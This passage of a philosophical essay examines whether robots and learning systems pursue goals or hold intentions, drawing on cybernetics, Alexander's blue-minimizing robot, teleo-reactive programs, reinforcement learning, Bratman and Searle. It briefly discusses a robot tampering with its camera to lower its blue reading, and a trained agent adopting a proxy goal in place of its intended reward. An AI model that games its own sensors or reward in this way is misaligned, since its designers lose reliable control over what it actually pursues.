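In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that these definitions included far too much. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object would be behaving if other things moved around it. They also left "correlation" undefined, and in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A firework would then be correlated with the field it lands in,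 because it ends up in a definite spatial relation to the field, even though it isn't trying to get there.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and controls steered the car instead of a driver. It makes little difference to predicting the car's path, but it matters a great deal if the man climbs a tree, because a driver might get out and wait for him, which the steering mechanism can't do.

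Israel Scheffler raised another problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. It can't be responding to signals from the mouse, because there is no mouse. Robot C likewise drives to where its station used to be, because it steers to reduce the distance left in its running total. So feedback can explain the pursuit of absent things, but only if something inside the machine stands in for them, which brings back the dispute about representation.

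### A heap that no robot is building

In *Exploiting Physical Constraints* (1996), Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst put small robots called Didabots in an arena with cubes scattered over the floor. The robots' only rule was to avoid obstacles by turning right when a sensor on the left detected something and left when a sensor on the right did.

The sensors faced outwards, so a robot that met a cube head-on didn't detect it and pushed it along. When a side sensor detected a second cube, the robot turned away and left the first cube beside the second. Over time, the cubes collected in heaps.

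Nothing in any Didabot responds to heaps, or even to the cube it is pushing, although anyone watching would say that the robots were tidying up. If somebody scattered a heap, they would start gathering the cubes again, which makes the heap look even more like a goal. The heaps depend on a gap between the sensors, and a sensor facing straight ahead would make the robots avoid the cubes altogether. Maris and te Boekhorst attribute the heaps to "behavioral error" in their paper's subtitle.

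What counts as success in this task also depends on an observer's interests. Maris and te Boekhorst counted a cube as lost once a robot had pushed it against a wall, but the robot behaves the same way whether it pushes a cube against a wall or against another cube.

The cubes already on the floor affect where the robots leave the next one, but this doesn't show that the group has the goal when no single robot does. Wind-blown sand also collects where there is already sand, and nobody thinks that the wind is trying to build a dune. The Didabots tend toward an end in the same way as the marble, although they use their own power.

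### Carrying out a program or pursuing a goal

Alexander concluded in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* that Robot A is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximiser chooses the action it expects to have the best outcome, whereas Robot A just carries out its program. The US Department of Homeland Security might have built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, but Alexander thought that this goal belonged to the department and was lost when somebody turned it into code. He also rejected more careful descriptions of the robot's goal, such as minimising whatever its visual system currently registers as blue, except for holograms. He compared such descriptions to an overfitted curve, which bends to pass through every stray point.

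The intelligent side module in his story can learn about the robot only by watching what it does, so the module might decide that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. When the lens makes the robot shoot yellow things, the module is ashamed but can't stop it. Even if the module sincerely intended to spare the yellow things, that wouldn't be the robot's intention in shooting, because the module's intention has no effect on the laser. List similarly says that an agent controls its actions only if its intentional states are the "difference-making causes" of them.

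In the comments below the post, several people tried to find a more modest goal for the robot. One suggested that it acts to keep its *perception* of blue low, much as a thermostat keeps its temperature reading within a range, but doubted that this applied to Robot A, whose program is to scan and shoot, not to notice that there is too much blue and get rid of it.

An engineer could build a robot that does fit the description by making it fire until the blue reading falls below the threshold. This robot would fire at the hologram forever, but with the lens on, it would destroy a yellow box and move on. We would expect both results if its goal were a low reading rather than a world without blue things.

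Some commenters objected that a robot with this goal would do better to tamper with its camera or shoot the camera. This shows that the feedback robot doesn't look for the easiest way to get a low reading, but it is weaker evidence that the robot has no such goal. A thermostat would get a high reading sooner if somebody held a match under its sensor, yet we can still say it works to keep the reading up. The disagreement is about whether pursuing a goal requires the ability to find new ways to reach it.

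Wei Dai, another commenter, imagined a robot that behaves exactly like Robot A but works by planning. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. It fires at the hologram every time because its prediction never changes.

We can tell the two robots apart by changing what is inside them, though not by watching them. If an engineer changed the planner's prediction so that cells stayed blue after a shot, the planner would no longer have a reason to fire. Robot A has no such prediction to change. Another commenter said that Robot A's decisions aren't controlled by how the future depends on them. This seems the best way to distinguish pursuing a goal from tending toward an outcome, and by this test Robot A only tends to destroy blue things.

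Wei Dai argued that the planner's goal is puzzling too, because the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells. Another commenter replied that the question of what they "actually want" matters to people, who can think about it, but that nothing in the robot could care about the answer.

### Rules arranged around a goal

Reactive rules can have a much closer connection to a goal than Robot A's rule does. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, described programs made of ordered if-then rules. "Teleo" refers to the goal and "reactive" to the constant checking of conditions. One of his examples drives a robot to a location, *loc*:

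1. If the robot is at *loc*, do nothing.
2. If the robot is facing *loc*, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

The robot checks the conditions continuously and carries out the first rule whose condition is true. Suppose it starts at (0, 0), facing north, and *loc* is (3, 4), with distances in metres. It is neither at *loc* nor facing it, so it rotates about 37 degrees to the east. The second rule then applies, and it drives five metres. If somebody moves it to (3, 0) on the way, *loc* is now due north, so the robot rotates back and drives four metres. If somebody moves it to *loc*, it stops.

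The order of the rules matters because each action normally makes a rule higher up the list apply. Rotating leads to facing *loc*, and moving forward leads to being there. Nilsson called this the *regression property*. A robot whose program has this property and a rule for every situation will always reach its goal if it makes no errors in sensing or acting, and occasional errors will only delay it.

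This program can more plausibly be said to pursue a goal than Robot A's, because rotating and driving have little in common except that they help the robot reach *loc*. The goal is also a separate value, which a person or another program can change while the robot is moving. To make Robot A look for something other than blue things, an engineer would have to rewrite its rule.

But the program contains no prediction that rotating will make the robot face *loc*. The programmer knew it would, and chose the rules by working backwards from the goal. If the robot is on ice and its wheels spin without turning it, it will keep spinning them. STRIPS, which Nilsson had helped to write, did its own working backwards from the goal, and could form a different plan if somebody changed its description of an action's effects.

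### Measuring goal-directedness

If pursuing a goal comes in degrees, measuring the degree would help. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure it objectively.

One of their targets was a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. To find out whether a mouse in a maze is trying to reach the cheese, we measure how well we can predict its turns by assuming that it is. The score is lowest if the mouse turns at random and highest if each junction has only one best turn and the mouse always takes it.

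Rajcic and Søgaard first considered unusual mazes. If a maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering is no different from searching perfectly. If the mouse can't avoid falling into a black hole, every route is again equally good, and the mouse could be trying to reach black holes. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system gets no score for a goal it can't affect, which may deal with these cases.

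Choosing which goal to test is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or only cheese it can eat now. If two mice are competing for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

The score can also depend on the environment. Robot A would score high for wanting fewer blue things in a room of blue boxes, but not in the hologram room, where the best move would be to shoot the projector.

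Rajcic and Søgaard also doubted that researchers could find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that the networks don't directly encode their goals.

That is weak evidence about goals in general. Sorting points into two groups is very different from pursuing something over time, and looking at raw weights is only one method. Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban network's plans in its activity during play. A stronger argument is that an animal may reach a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, in which cells in mouse brains tracked the animal's progress through a task.

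Their conclusion still seems too strong. Somebody has to choose the goal and the environment before measuring anything, but after that the score depends on what the system does. Not knowing exactly what the mouse wants doesn't mean that it wants nothing, just as not knowing whether the frog sees flies or food doesn't mean that it sees nothing. We could also learn more about what the mouse wants by replacing the cheese with yellow wax.

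### Learning from consequences

An animal that walks towards food may not be pursuing a goal. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger tested this with chicks and a moving food bowl. The bowl retreated at twice a chick's speed when the chick walked towards it, and followed at twice the chick's speed when the chick walked away. The chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it, but they mostly kept chasing it. Rajcic and Søgaard report that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson reached a similar conclusion, that approaching food isn't in itself intentional.

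A *reinforcement-learning* agent can do better than the chicks, because it changes its behaviour according to the rewards it gets. Suppose a version of Robot A stores a value *V* for firing at blue and updates it after each shot:

*V* ← *V* + ½(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the shot destroys something and 0 if it doesn't. After many successful shots, *V* is close to 1. Three shots at the hologram reduce it to about 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If the robot values moving on without firing at 0.2, it now stops firing. The results of its shots have changed its behaviour, which never happens to Robot A. But it receives the same signal from a real blue box as from the hologram, so it will ignore the next real box too.

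In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that systems of this kind meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thought that a system that also uses a model of its environment to search through future possibilities can act for reasons. Wei Dai's grid robot comes closer to acting for reasons than the robot that only updates *V*.

Engineers often stop a system's learning before they put it to use. If they fix *V* at 1, the learning robot behaves just like Robot A. The closest equivalent in animals is a habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then made the pellets sickening. The rats pressed less, even in a test where the lever delivered nothing. But Adams found that rats with much more practice kept pressing. Their habit had formed because of its consequences but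 no longer depended on them. The same is true of the robot's behavior once its learning has stopped.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) gives two conditions for agency in AI systems and treats them as essentially equivalent. It must be useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals, and the system must adapt robustly in a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. But a system can meet the first condition without meeting the second. "It wants to win" is a very useful description of AlphaGo's policy network, but the network can do nothing except play Go.

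Ward also notes that an agent trained with a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. An engineer might reward a robot for destroying blue boxes but get one that aims for low blue readings. If every blue reading in training came from a box, she couldn't tell which goal the robot had until it encountered a blue hologram.

### Deciding and staying committed

A device could pursue a goal without intending anything in the sense that a person intends to catch an early train. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman explained intentions by their role in planning. Once a traveller decides to take the train, she has settled how to travel and doesn't keep reconsidering without a new reason. Her decision also constrains her other plans, because she has to work out how to get to the station and can't rationally plan to be somewhere else at the time. Desires don't constrain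 her in this way, since she can want both to catch the train and to stay at a party, even if she can't do both.

None of the three robots has an intention of this kind. Robot A never has to decide anything, because the blue value is either above the threshold or not. Robot B's switch persists, but the robot makes no other plans for it to constrain. Robot C heads for its station when its battery is low, but it hasn't compared this with anything else it could do.

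Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of Bratman's account into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They began with a story about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but then does something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and it now brings a beer even after the owner has said not to bother. After another repair, Willie's commitments end when they become impossible to fulfil, so it smashes the last bottle to end its commitment to bring it.

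To describe the right amount of commitment, Cohen and Levesque defined a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if

- it believes that *p* is false now,
- it has the goal that *p* be true later, and
- it won't give up this goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

They also allowed a goal to depend on a further condition, such as the owner's still wanting the beer, which prevents Willie's second mistake. The definition also rules out smashing the bottle, because until Willie gives up the goal, it is aiming for a future in which the owner gets the beer.

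Intending to do something is then having a persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man plans to kill his uncle and is so agitated while driving to find him that he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not believe he was about to do so.

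Robot B isn't committed enough to meet this definition, because its switch turns off after ten seconds whether or not the robot has found the ball. Robot C is closer. If a total above zero counts as a belief that it isn't home yet, the robot keeps its goal until it believes it has arrived. But it can't come to believe that the journey is impossible, so if somebody built a wall around the station, it would push against the wall until its battery ran out. The definition also assumes that the agent has beliefs and goals, so it can't help us decide whether Robot C has any.

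### Acting without a plan

People do many things intentionally without planning them. In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle gave the example of a person who gets up and paces while thinking over a problem. He said this person has an *intention in action* but no *prior intention*. An intention in action is part of the action and causes the bodily movement. It also represents itself as causing that movement, so it isn't satisfied if the movement has some other cause.

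The brain surgeon Wilder Penfield could make a patient's hand move by stimulating the brain, and the patient would say that Penfield had done it. The hand moved without an intention in action. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly wrote in 1943 that an experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain sets off a movement but not a purpose. William James described the reverse case, an intention in action without the movement, in a patient with no feeling in his arm. If somebody held the arm down while the patient's eyes were shut and told him to raise it, he was surprised to find afterwards that it hadn't moved.

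We can produce both cases in Robot A. If an engineer connects the laser directly to the battery, it fires without the blue signal. If she cuts the wire to the laser, the signal comes on but the laser doesn't fire. The signal therefore has the same place between perception and movement as an intention in action. But Searle would also require the signal to represent the shot, and to represent itself as the shot's cause. On Millikan's view, the signal of a robot with the right history is partly a command to fire, but that doesn't make it a command about its own effects.

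Harry Frankfurt required less in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He thought a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it happens. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls, but she is still guiding the car because she is ready to steer or brake. Frankfurt thought animals act too. A spider acts when it walks across the floor, but not when a boy moves its legs with strings.

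Robot A doesn't guide its shots, and nothing corrects Robot B's turn while the ball is out of sight. But if Robot C swerves around a chair on its way home, its total changes and it corrects its heading. Even so, the robot may not be guiding the movement, but only containing a mechanism that does. Frankfurt didn't think people guide the widening of their pupils, although a mechanism in the eye adjusts it to the light. A spider can break off its walk to catch a fly or run away, so its walk depends on more than a single reflex. Little besides the total affects Robot C's journey home, so that journey is more like the widening of a pupil than the spider's walk.

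Even if Robot C passes, it may not intend anything. Frankfurt distinguished guided movement from actions that the agent intends to perform, and the spider's walk may be only guided movement.

On the view Thompson took from Anscombe, an intention isn't an inner state, so lacking such a state wouldn't count against Robot C's having intentions. But Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, and can usually say why. Robot C can't do either, and Alexander's side module doesn't have that kind of knowledge, because it learns about the robot only by watching it.

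### Can an intention be implicit?

Brooks held that a robot can behave intelligently without any explicit representation of its intentions. His robots support this claim, but it doesn't follow that they had implicit intentions rather than none at all.

There are reasons to accept implicit intentions. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program for thinking that it should get its queen out early. The description was useful for understanding how the rival played, although no part of that program contained such a rule. People have implicit aims too. Someone may always stand at a certain distance from the person she is talking to without having decided to. But if she learns that this makes her seem cold, she can think about it and stand closer. Allen's bottom layer kept the robot away from obstacles, but Allen could not consider whether to let something come nearer.

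Whether an implicit intention is enough depends on what it has to do. Suppose we want Robot C to put off going home until a visitor has left. If the robot stores "go home when the battery is low" as an item that other parts of its program can read, one of those parts can postpone the trip. If the aim exists only in how the motors are wired to the battery gauge, no other part can postpone the trip or take the aim into account. So an implicit intention can guide a movement, as Frankfurt required, but it can't play the role in planning that Bratman described.

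The closest thing to a prior intention in Brooks's robots was the angle and distance that Allen's exploring layer explicitly stored. These settled where the robot would go, and they persisted while it dodged people. But Allen had no other plans for the destination to affect, so it couldn't, for example, decide to charge its battery before a long journey.
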